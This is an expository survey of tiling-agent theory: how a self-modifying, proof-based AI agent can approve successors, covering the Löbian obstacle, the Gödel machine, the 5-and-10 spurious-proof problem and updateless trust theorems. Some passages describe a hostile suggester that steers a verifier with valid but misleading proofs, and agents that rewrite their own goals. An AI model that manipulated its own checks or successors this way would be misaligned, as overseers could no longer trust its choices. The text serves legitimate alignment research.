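The design still faces the Löbian obstacle. The theory can grow only by schemas that Lean can certify, and if Lean is consistent, it can't certify its own soundness schema. A program that strengthened its theory this way would depend on one fixed outside theory that it could not justify.

*climber* only adds axioms, so it never withdraws a theorem. In namin's companion project, *defeater*, a language model proposes certified exceptions, which can change earlier conclusions. Reasoning about the coin needs something like this, because "the action pays $30 on average" should no longer count in the action's favour once the agent learns that the suggester has seen the coin. But someone has to propose the exception, and a suggester that profits from leaving it out would not propose it.

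## How one suggester-verifier agent approves another

A suggester can propose any action, including replacing the whole agent with a new version. The verifier checks this proposal like any other, so the suggester must prove that the replacement is at least as good as the fallback. This is hard because the new version will have its own suggester, and nobody knows yet what that suggester will find. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares derived the target theorem from three premises, only one of which requires trust in the successor's reasoning.

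### The three premises

The parent has made observation o and is considering action a, which would put a successor in control. The successor will make one observation o′ and then take one action. It has the same design as its parent, with its own suggester σ′, fallback policy f′ and theory T′. Let π′(o′) stand for the action that it will actually take after observing o′. The other symbols describe what may happen next:

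- P′(o′) is the probability that the successor observes o′.
- EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility if it then takes action a′.
- p∗ is the probability that the successor never gets to act as designed, for example because the power fails, and u∗ is the expected utility in that case.

The parent reasons in T, which has to prove all three premises. Σ means a sum over every possible observation o′.

- Installation: EU(o, a) = p∗ · u∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))
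- Fallback: p∗ · u∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))
- Trust: for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

The installation premise is that action a puts the successor in charge. The fallback premise is that if the successor did nothing but follow f′, the result would be at least as good, on average, as if the parent followed f now. The trust premise is the soundness schema for T′.

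### The proof

The parent argues as follows:

1. For every o′, either π′(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′), or T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′).
2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as f′(o′), then it is at least as good.
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).
4. p∗ · u∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ p∗ · u∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′))
5. EU(o, a) ≥ p∗ · u∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′))
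6. EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

The parent gets line 1 by reading the successor's verifier. Only line 2 uses the trust premise. The schema applies because there are finitely many observations and actions, so a single number can encode a pair of them. Line 3 combines the two cases in line 1. Line 4 multiplies each inequality by the probability of its observation and adds the results. Lines 5 and 6 use the installation and fallback premises, and line 6 is the target theorem.

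The argument does not depend on the new suggester σ′, so σ′ could be far cleverer than anything the parent contains or could guess at random. The parent relies on the successor's verifier and fallback, which are simple enough to inspect.

The successor's target theorem has the same form as the parent's, so a grandparent can approve the parent using the same six-line proof. If the theories are sound, each replacement is at least as good in expectation as the fallback it replaces.

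The proof doesn't exclude successors with barnacles, such as one whose verifier also requires a proof of some extra demand B. Line 1 still holds because anything that passes the stricter check also passes the original one. Such a successor would reject good proposals and use its fallback more often, but the fallback limits the loss. In the 2013 design, a successor with the same extra demand might have done nothing at all.

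If T and T′ are the same theory, line 2 runs into the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the line only if it already proves that every action, after every observation, is at least as good as the fallback action, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. For the agent that runs a mine's pumps at half power by default, T would have to prove that switching them off is no worse.

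### A worked example

Suppose that utility is the probability that the mine stays dry for a year, and that the old fallback gives 0.5. The suggester proposes a new control program that will first measure the level of a nearby river. The river will be low with probability 0.45 and high with probability 0.45. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the new program breaks down before it can act, and the chance of a dry year falls to 0.2. The new fallback gives 0.6 when the river is low and 0.5 when it is high. The left side of the fallback premise is then:

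0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.515

This is more than 0.5, so the parent can approve the rewrite if it can also prove the other two premises. It doesn't need to know what the new suggester will find. The expected utility of the rewrite is 0.605 if the suggester later finds a pumping schedule worth 0.8 when the river is low, and 0.515 if it never finds anything.

The premise concerns only the new fallback's average value, so the fallback doesn't have to be better in every case. For example, values of 0.8 for a low river and 0.3 for a high one would give the same total.

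The parent can also reject a rewrite that would have turned out well. If a breakdown were certain to flood the mine, the total would be 0.495 and the fallback premise would fail. With the schedule worth 0.8, the rewrite would still have been worth 0.585, but the parent can't count on a schedule that nobody has found. To include it, the parent would have to prove something about the suggester's future success, a kind of prediction the design avoids. A designer who wants the parent to accept more rewrites therefore has to give the successors better fallbacks.

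### Agents in causal graphs

The installation premise is an assumption about how the world responds to the parent's action. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes a class of environments in which the parent can derive this premise. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. An agent occupies one node, A, with an arrow in from its observation node, O, and arrows out to whatever its action affects. If one of the affected nodes, A′, can also contain an agent, the first agent can construct a successor there.

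The target theorem now compares two interventions on the graph:

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

E[U | …] is the expected utility under the stated conditions. do(A := a) means that we set node A to a and let the rest of the graph follow its usual rules. This differs from an ordinary "if", which creates the 5-and-10 problem. In that problem, once a theory proves that the agent won't take an action, every claim that begins "if the agent takes it" becomes true.

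In Soares's basic version, the parent must prove that A′ will behave like π′ with probability 1. The mine's agent could not prove this, since its new program has a 0.1 chance of breaking down. Few agents could meet this requirement outside a mathematical model. The obstacles Soares mentioned include cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents that try to control the same node.

The relaxed version drops the requirement of certainty and puts the risk into the fallback premise:

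P(failure) · E[U | failure] + P(success) · E[U | do(A′ := f′(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

Here success means that A′ behaves like π′, and the parent calculates the whole left side assuming that it has observed o and taken action a. In the example, this calculation gave 0.515. The parent no longer needs a separate installation premise, because the laws of probability let it divide the expected utility between success and failure. Soares showed that, with suitable definitions, this is the same proof as the one above, with p∗ as the probability that installation fails.

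The definitions matter when one cause affects both the installation and the result. Suppose installation fails mainly in hot weather, when the river is low. Successful installations then tend to coincide with a high river, when the fallback does worse. The parent must therefore use the fallback's value given that installation succeeded. The inequality above uses the value the fallback would have if someone forced the program into place in all weather, which would be too high. Soares's definitions for translating the proof into the 2014 notation use the correct value.

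### Botworld

Soares used MIRI's *Botworld* as an example of a world that fits these requirements. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change by fixed rules at each time step, and it is used to study agents that are part of their environment. A Botworld robot and the processor that runs its program are both part of the grid, whereas in many models of AI the agent is outside the world and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it. *Exploring Botworld* explains that the purpose was to study how complex agents deal with simple games, rather than to host programming contests.

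To turn a Botworld game into a causal graph, Soares gave each square a node at each time step, plus one for its partly updated state between steps. Each robot also has a node at each time step in every square it might occupy. Between two steps, every tick of the robot's processor has its own node, so the graph includes the computation the robot uses to choose its action.

A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that it controls two kinds of later node. One represents the same robot a step later, in its own square or a neighbouring one. The other represents a new robot with a different processor, which the first robot builds in its own square. In both cases the robot determines what program a later node will contain, so self-modification and construction are the same operation in Botworld, as the theory of tiling agents assumes.

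Soares described why the graph's structure suits the proof, but did not write it out for a particular robot. So Botworld gives good reason to think the premises about the environment can hold in at least one fully specified world. The trust premise is just as hard to satisfy in Botworld as in any other world, because it depends on what T proves about T′.

### Theories for an endless line of agents

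A finite chain of theories satisfies the trust premise for any definition of expected utility, until its levels run out. The sound descending sequence of Christiano and Fallenstein never runs out, but each theory in it can prove the next one sound only for Π1 statements. Line 2 would therefore have to be about Π1 statements, and a comparison of expected utilities often isn't one. For example, when utility is 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise, "waiting is at least as good as pressing now" implies that someone will press it later, and no finite calculation could refute that.

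Fallenstein and Soares solved this by giving later steps less weight. Suppose that each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and that step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Let u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on be the expected utilities at each step if the agent takes the proposed action, and let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be those for the fallback. The target theorem becomes:

u₀ + u₁/2 + u₂/4 + … ≥ v₀ + v₁/2 + v₂/4 + …

Both sums are infinite, so a computer can't simply add them up. But it can limit the error from stopping early. The weights after step N add up to exactly 1/2ᴺ. After step 3, for example, the remaining weights are 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 1/8. Let U(N) be the left sum up to step N, and V(M) the right sum up to step M. The target theorem is equivalent to this statement:

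for every N and M, U(N) + 1/2ᴺ ≥ V(M)

The equivalence has a short proof:

1. Suppose that the target theorem is true. The steps after N add at most 1/2ᴺ to the left sum, so U(N) + 1/2ᴺ is at least the whole left sum. This is at least the whole right sum, which is at least V(M).
2. Suppose instead that the second statement is true. As N grows, U(N) + 1/2ᴺ approaches the whole left sum, which must therefore be at least V(M) for every M. As M grows, V(M) approaches the whole right sum, so the target theorem is true.

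If a program can compute every uₜ and vₜ as an exact fraction, checking the inequality for any particular N and M is a finite calculation, so the target theorem is Π1. An agent reasoning in Tₙ can conclude that if its successor proves such an inequality in Tₙ₊₁, the inequality is true, which is all that line 2 requires.

In the button example, let the utility be 1 at every step from the press onwards and 0 before it, and let the fallback be to press now. Suppose a suggester proposes waiting. Waiting gives u₀ = 0, so for N = 0 the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. Pressing now gives v₀ = v₁ = 1, so for M = 1 the right side is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Since 1 is less than 1.5, the check fails. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now, so the agent presses the button.

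The target theorem requires only that an action be "at least as good". This matters because the claim that the action is strictly better is existential, meaning it is true exactly when some N and M satisfy U(N) > V(M) + 1/2ᴹ. A parent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can't rely on an existential theorem.

Fallenstein and Soares stated that a result like the six-line proof follows for discounted utility, but did not have space for all the details. One detail is that the successor's step 0 is the parent's step 1. With weights of 1/2ᵗ, the successor gives every step twice the weight its parent did, so both rank the successor's actions in the same order. If the weights fell quickly at first and slowly later, the successor could prefer actions that its parent would have rejected.

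Halving the weight at every step makes the agent very short-sighted. Everything after step 30 counts, in total, for less than a billionth as much as step 0. Weights of 0.999ᵗ would also work, since they add up to 1,000, and would make the agent more patient. But the weights must have a finite sum, so the distant future eventually counts for almost nothing. An owner who cares as much about the mine being dry in a century as next year can use equal weights over a long enough period, but not forever.

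### Gödel machines

The term "target theorem" comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself on the basis of proofs. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program unchanged. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of its software, including the searcher.

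If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it will continue to work and search, and might find a better rewrite later. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) uses this fact in a "global optimality theorem", which states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one, because the value of waiting includes the chance of finding the larger one.

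Schmidhuber gave a similar answer to the question of what stops later rewrites from doing harm. The utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of later ones, so a proof that the first is worth making already accounts for them. The machine therefore needs no separate method for improving its method of improvement. It could even change its utility function, but only if it proved that the change was good by the standard of its current one.

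The optimality theorem generally requires more than consistent axioms, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. Consistency is enough if the machine has a fixed lifespan and a finite calculation could settle which choice has the higher utility. Otherwise, any target theorem the axioms prove must also be true.

### Why the proof fails for a Gödel machine

In the terms of the 2014 design, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback. Fallenstein and Soares found that their proof fails in two places for a Gödel machine.

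The trust premise runs into the Löbian obstacle when the machine considers a successor that checks proofs in the same theory T.

The comparison with the fallback also fails. The mine's old fallback is a simple program, so the parent can reason about its value without trusting anyone's proofs. But the value of remaining a Gödel machine depends on what that machine will do after it finds proofs in T. To show that a rewrite is better, T has to prove an upper limit on that value, and T can't prove its own consistency. If T were inconsistent, every proposal would have a valid proof, and the suggester might happen to propose the best possible action. So if a rewrite is worth 0.7 and the best possible action is worth 1, T can't rule out that the unchanged machine would get 1.

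A verifier can sometimes prove that an action is strictly better than the fallback, although Fallenstein and Soares concluded that it never can. Schmidhuber gave the example of a machine whose initial program spends a long time on preparations, even though it could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Suppose each press takes one step and earns 1, nothing earns more per step, and 100 steps remain. Ignoring the time the rewrite takes, a machine that starts pressing now earns 100, while one that waits a single step earns at most 99. The limit of 99 follows from the rules of the environment, whatever the unchanged machine might later prove, so the proof doesn't depend on the consistency of T.

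The objection is much stronger against another of Schmidhuber's examples, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher. A self-improving machine should be able to make small improvements like this often. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove such a change worthwhile, since the rewrite takes so little time. But a faster searcher mostly finds the same rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they are, the machine would have to trust proofs in its own theory.

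Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and noted that some environments and utility functions make a target theorem impossible to prove. These limits did not trouble him, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". The comparison with humans seems wrong for the faster proof searcher, because an engineer who believes that the machine's axioms are sound has a good reason to install the searcher, but the machine can't use that reason.

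So the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Schmidhuber showed what follows if the machine proves a target theorem and the theorem is true. Fallenstein and Soares showed that the natural proof of that theorem is unavailable when the machine rewrites itself into a similar machine, which should be the usual case.

### Tests in place of proofs

Recent systems named after the Gödel machine don't use proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't, in practice, be proved to help. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Their system lets a coding agent edit its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps every version that can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from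 20% to 50%. The agents' language model and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed the same.

An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) therefore pooled the results of each agent and all its descendants. If an agent passes 3 tests out of 10 and each of its two descendants passes 8 out of 10, the pooled score is 19 out of 30. They proved that a perfect measure of an agent's potential descendants would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices, but only if proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable and the final agent is all that matters.

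The original Gödel machine has a single life, and fully testing one way of behaving could take all of it. Schmidhuber wanted proofs partly because the machine can use a proof to predict the result of a test it has no time to run. Systems that can repeat their tests avoid the Löbian obstacle, because they judge a successor by its results and don't have to trust its reasoning, but they have no guarantee about situations the tests leave out.

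The tests also limit how far such a system can improve. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that progress stalled under a fixed test once the agents were too good for their scores to distinguish them. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve as well. A new evaluator replaces an old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then deletes the old one's scores.

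## Maximizers, satisficers and agents with a fallback

In the 2014 design, the suggester has to prove only that its proposal is at least as good as the fallback. Some designers might demand a proof that no other action is better, while others might be content with a proof that the action is good enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compared three such rules. Write EU(b) for the expected utility of action b. An agent may take b only if it can prove the statement for its type:

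- Maximizer: EU(b) ≥ EU(c) for every available action c
- Satisficer: EU(b) ≥ θ, where θ is a fixed threshold
- Meliorizer: EU(b) ≥ EU(f), where f is the fallback action

### Why a proof-based maximizer does not tile

Suppose a maximizer can either write two numbers in the registers or build a successor to do it. It may build the successor only if it can prove that building is at least as good as every alternative. One alternative is to write 2 and 6 immediately, which earns the full $20, so the maximizer must prove that the successor's search will succeed. The 2013 criterion "∅ or G" did not require this proof. A maximizer can't use that criterion because a plan that may end in ∅ is worse than one that certainly leads to G.

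Trusting the successor's proofs doesn't help, because the soundness schema for the successor's theory only lets the parent conclude that any action the successor takes will be the best one available to it. The parent still can't conclude that the successor will find a proof and act.

The parent also has to compare this successor with every other program it could install, including one that searches twice as fast. If the problem is worth delegating, the parent can't list the successor's options, so it can't prove that the successor will find the best of them. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note on these rules written after the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein remarked that realistic agents usually can't find the optimal action, much less prove that it is optimal.

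### The 5-and-10 problem

A proof-based maximizer can fail even when choosing between two options that are easy to evaluate. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. Vladimir Slepnev described a system that looks, for each action, for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets n dollars". The system then takes the action with the highest n. The intended proofs give $5 for one action and $10 for the other, so the agent should take the $10.

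In logic, however, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose that the agent proves these two statements instead:

- If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5.
- If the agent takes the $10, it gets $1.

It then takes the $5. Since it doesn't take the $10, the second statement is true. The agent gets $5 less than it could have without proving anything false, so using a sound theory doesn't prevent this mistake.

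Such proofs do exist, as Slepnev showed with a concrete agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which his system was meant to model.) The agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Q searches through all possible proofs for a proof of this statement, X:

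if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it does not, it gets at most $5

The second half looks false, because the agent would get $10. But T proves X:

1. Suppose that T proves X. Q will then find a proof and give it to the agent.
2. The agent will check the proof and take the $5.
3. The first half of X is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent did take the $5.
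4. T can carry out this argument, so T proves "if T proves X, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5. Q behaves like a hostile suggester, and the verifier can't stop it because the proof is valid and its conclusion is true.

The same thing can happen without a hostile program. Slepnev considered a version in which a long calculation has to run before the agent gets its $10. A non-spurious proof that the $10 is better has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it and may be much shorter. A search that begins with actions likely to have short proofs could therefore find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payment of nothing, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice, even though the proof doesn't depend on the calculation's result.

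Fallenstein's note points to Slepnev's repairs. In one of them, "playing chicken", the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. This rules out the misleading statement about the $10:

1. T proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" from the rules of the game.
2. If T also proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $1", T would prove that the agent does not take the $10.
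3. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, so T would have proved something false.

A sound theory therefore can't prove the misleading statement. But before the agent compares its options, it has to know that no proof of any length rules out any of its actions, and no program can determine in general whether such a proof exists.

### Why a satisficer escapes and a meliorizer may not

A satisficer needs to prove only one statement about one action. Suppose that G is "the agent gets at least $7". The agent may take action b if it proves do(b) → G. It then takes b, so the statement is true only if G is true. If T proved that taking the $5 leads to G, the agent could take the $5 and make the theorem false, so a sound T cannot prove this. Fallenstein pointed out that the 2013 criterion avoids the problem for the same reason.

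An agent with a fallback has to compare two actions but takes only one. Fallenstein considered a meliorizer that looks for proofs of "if the agent takes b, it gets m" and "if the agent takes the fallback, it gets n", with m greater than n. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. The agent might prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $1. It would then take the $5, which makes the statement about the fallback vacuously true. Slepnev's construction works here too, with these two statements in place of X. The agent does worse than its fallback, which the design was supposed to prevent.

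The note offers no separate remedy for this case, but *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* avoids it by defining expected utility, EU(o, a), for every observation and action, whether or not the agent ever takes that action. If the value of taking the $10 is 10, it stays 10 when the agent takes the $5. The target theorem "taking the $5 is at least as good as taking the $10" is then false, so a sound theory can't prove it. Soares made the same choice when he defined EU through interventions on a causal graph.

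This definition leaves the designers to decide what would happen if the agent took an action it won't take. This is easy when the agent is choosing whether to take money from a table. It is harder when someone has predicted the agent's choice, because the designers must decide whether a different choice would have come with a different prediction. The definition also doesn't prevent the endless delay in the button story, where the value of waiting is the value of whatever the same agent does next.

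### What satisficing and meliorizing cost

A satisficer has no reason to do better than its threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the example of an agent with a threshold of 2·10¹⁵ that can find a plan worth 10¹⁶. It could simply carry out that plan. But it may also choose at random, with a 30% chance of the good plan, a 60% chance of nothing and a 10% chance of a loss of 10¹⁶. The expected utility is:

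0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵

This equals the threshold, so the agent's rule permits a 10% chance of disaster even though the good plan is available with certainty. A parent that prefers the certain plan could still approve a successor that chooses the gamble, since both choices pass the test.

A threshold of 10¹⁶ would rule out the gamble. But if circumstances changed and the best possible plan were worth 9·10¹⁵, the agent would do nothing. The designer has to choose the threshold before anyone knows what the agent or its successors will be able to achieve.

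A meliorizer can adjust to circumstances because its standard depends on its fallback, but it may settle for very little. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, a disaster threatens all 7 billion people on Earth. If the fallback saves nobody, a plan that saves 1,000 people passes the test. The agent may carry out that plan even if a longer search would have found a way to save everyone. The gamble above would also pass if the fallback were worth nothing.

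The agent could treat the first plan as a new fallback and keep searching for a better one. Someone would still have to decide when to stop, and proving that the search is worth continuing would require predicting what the suggester will find. The meliorizer tiles because its parent doesn't have to make such predictions, so its weak standard is hard to separate from its main advantage.

### A maximizer that uses probabilities

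An agent that can't prove which action is best may still be able to estimate which is best. To do this, it needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled, including statements about what its own program will do. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and revises them as it computes for longer. It treats them as prices in a market and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

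In 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* set out four assumptions under which a maximizer of expected utility keeps choosing successors that are also maximizers. At each step, a program selects both an action and the program that will run next. The assumptions are:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the particular action the agent will take.
- The environment is fair, which means that it responds to what the agent does and does not penalize it for being a maximizer.
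- The agent can work out the next move of any program that it might hand control to.
- The agent's present estimates agree with what it expects its future estimates to be, even after it assumes that it will take a certain action.

Suppose that another program seems to be a better successor than a maximizer. At the next step, a maximizer could compute that program's move and copy it. Since the environment is fair, the copied move is worth as much as the original, so the agent gains nothing by handing control to a program with a different decision rule. The first and last assumptions let the present agent use this argument without knowing what the move will be. The argument concerns only the next step, so it can be repeated at every later step.

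The post illustrates the third assumption with an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". The agent is slightly uncertain about the steps, but another program can perform them correctly. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can dance just as well without giving up control. Otherwise, it has a good reason to hand over control, even though the environment is fair. This is a strong assumption for self-improving agents, because an agent can't compute the moves of a much more intelligent program.

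The first assumption can fail when someone predicts the agent's choices. Suppose the agent picks heads or tails and loses if a predictor guesses its choice, and the predictor always guesses correctly. An agent using causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause while the prediction stays fixed, so after each loss it calculates that the other side would have won. It ends up valuing heads and tails at 0.5 each, but "I take an action" at 0. An agent using evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken it. This agent values all three at 0, so the assumption holds. The 2018 result is about this kind of agent.

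The post acknowledged weaknesses in the proof. The proof relies on exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies the relevant ones only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent occasionally explores by taking an action it doesn't consider best. But without exploration, the agent has no reliable estimates for actions it never takes. A commenter objected that logical inductors do not become certain of every true statement, even in the limit. The author replied that the argument needs certainty only for statements the agent settles in time, but later expressed less confidence in the fourth assumption. The post also left open how such an agent would handle the button.

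### Updateless agents

Ordinary maximizers can have a reason to rewrite themselves that is unrelated to proofs. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay after heads, because by then paying only loses them $10. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, so such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself into one that pays.

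Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, using its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. It therefore pays the $10. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, gave what they believed were the first tiling theorems for this theory. They defined one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones.

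Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of the theory that chooses a policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The theorem assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour that results from it. Every policy that includes rewrites is therefore only as good as one with the same behaviour and no rewrites, so the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes a rewrite. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, and no version of the agent has to trust another.

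UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, which is more realistic but can lead to coordination failures. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press before the second, though it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red on the other press, red is worth 5r dollars on average and green is worth 10(1 − r). It therefore chooses red when r is above two thirds, although pressing green both times would be better. Such an agent might benefit from a rewrite that makes it press green.

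A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The paper's second theorem does this by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's separate responses is too. Demski and colleagues called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### How an agent can trust a choice it has not made

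The third theorem derives more of this trust from what the agent knows about its own decision rule. Suppose that tonight a robot could solder its circuits so that it will run a mine's pumps at full power if it sees a high river tomorrow. It could also go through the same motions without changing anything. With the names of the assumptions in brackets, the proof runs as follows:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot will choose full power at a high river anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness).
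2. This is worth no more than the best pair of choices, which consists of an action tonight that changes no circuits and a response to the high river.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the robot's best action tonight, given that it will later choose whichever response belongs to that pair (Faith in Joint Argmax).
4. The response in the best pair is also the one that looks best when the robot considers the high river separately (Action Coordination).
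5. The robot knows that it will choose whichever response looks best in this way, so the condition in line 3 only repeats what it already knows (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).
6. Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best action tonight that changes no circuits.

The robot doesn't need to know which response it will choose, so the proof respects the Vingean principle. However, the theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes the response to exactly one observation, and that the new response is not itself a rewrite. Every rewrite in the model must also be certain to work. Demski and colleagues thought they could relax the restriction to one response considerably, but expected some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent never sees the full consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

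They considered Faith in Joint Argmax nearly a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to know what it will choose later, but it must either know how good that choice will be or overestimate it. This is like knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The agent must also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to probabilistic reasoning, as Armstrong had observed, but such self-reference can still lead to contradictions. Demski and colleagues suggested avoiding them with the system by Christiano and colleagues. That system has its own version of the button problem, so using it could bring back the endless delay.

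### Agents with limited time to think

A real agent's prior also includes guesses about mathematics that it has not had time to check. An updateless agent that stuck to these early guesses would make arbitrary decisions. Demski and colleagues wanted an updateless agent to use what it learns by thinking, unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrated the idea with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They conjectured that a logical inductor with further constraints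 could treat its own thinking like the practice flips, but did not prove a tiling theorem for such an agent.

*Coherent care*, an essay written in preparation for a further tiling theorem, acknowledges another drawback of depending on a prior. A causal or evidential agent can decide from its present beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, and it is unclear which prior is right. The essay considers this a serious drawback for questions of trust between humans and AI systems, which may not describe the world in the same terms.

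*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the strongest assumption in the third theorem with a weaker one. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a rewrite by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't increase the error. If the agent faces its decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error tends to zero, given either conditions on how its choices affect each other or a commitment to try every combination of choices infinitely often but ever more rarely. The robot could test these combinations by pretending to solder, which would let it learn their value without making irreversible changes.

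An average that tends to zero still allows occasional large errors. If the agent made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would make only seven in the first million rounds, and the average would still tend to zero. But one mistaken rewrite may spoil all later decisions. The result is also still restricted to one changed response, and it assumes that parent and successor share the same probabilities. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records another line of work, which aims to improve the theorems by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate. This might help in cases like the red and green buttons, where each instance has to guess what the other will do.

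### Goal, decision rule or trust

The 2018 result preserves both the decision rule and the goal, since every agent in the line maximizes expected utility with the same utility function. The fourth assumption already includes trust in later estimates, so the result does not establish it.

*Understanding Trust* concludes that an updateless agent trusts its later versions, in the sense that it sees nothing to gain by changing them. This trust doesn't weaken from one version to the next, because all the versions use the same prior and utility function. A proof-based parent, by contrast, trusts a successor when it can rely on the successor's proofs, and that kind of trust runs out in a chain of theories. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description for this research, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications.

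The third theorem covers only rewrites that change the agent's response to a single observation. A new goal would usually change many responses, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would refuse to replace its goal. The first two theorems cover larger rewrites, but all three show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer a rewrite. The agent may still accept one that makes no difference to expected utility, even if it adds a demand to the goal. The 2018 post breaks such ties with a rule that the agent remains a maximizer whenever another program would be equally good.

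These theorems also do little to explain how an agent could approve an improvement. The idealized updateless agent already finds its best response to every observation, so a faster version of its program would be no better. A real agent with a slow proof search could gain a lot from a faster one, but it would need some way to judge whether the new version is reliable.
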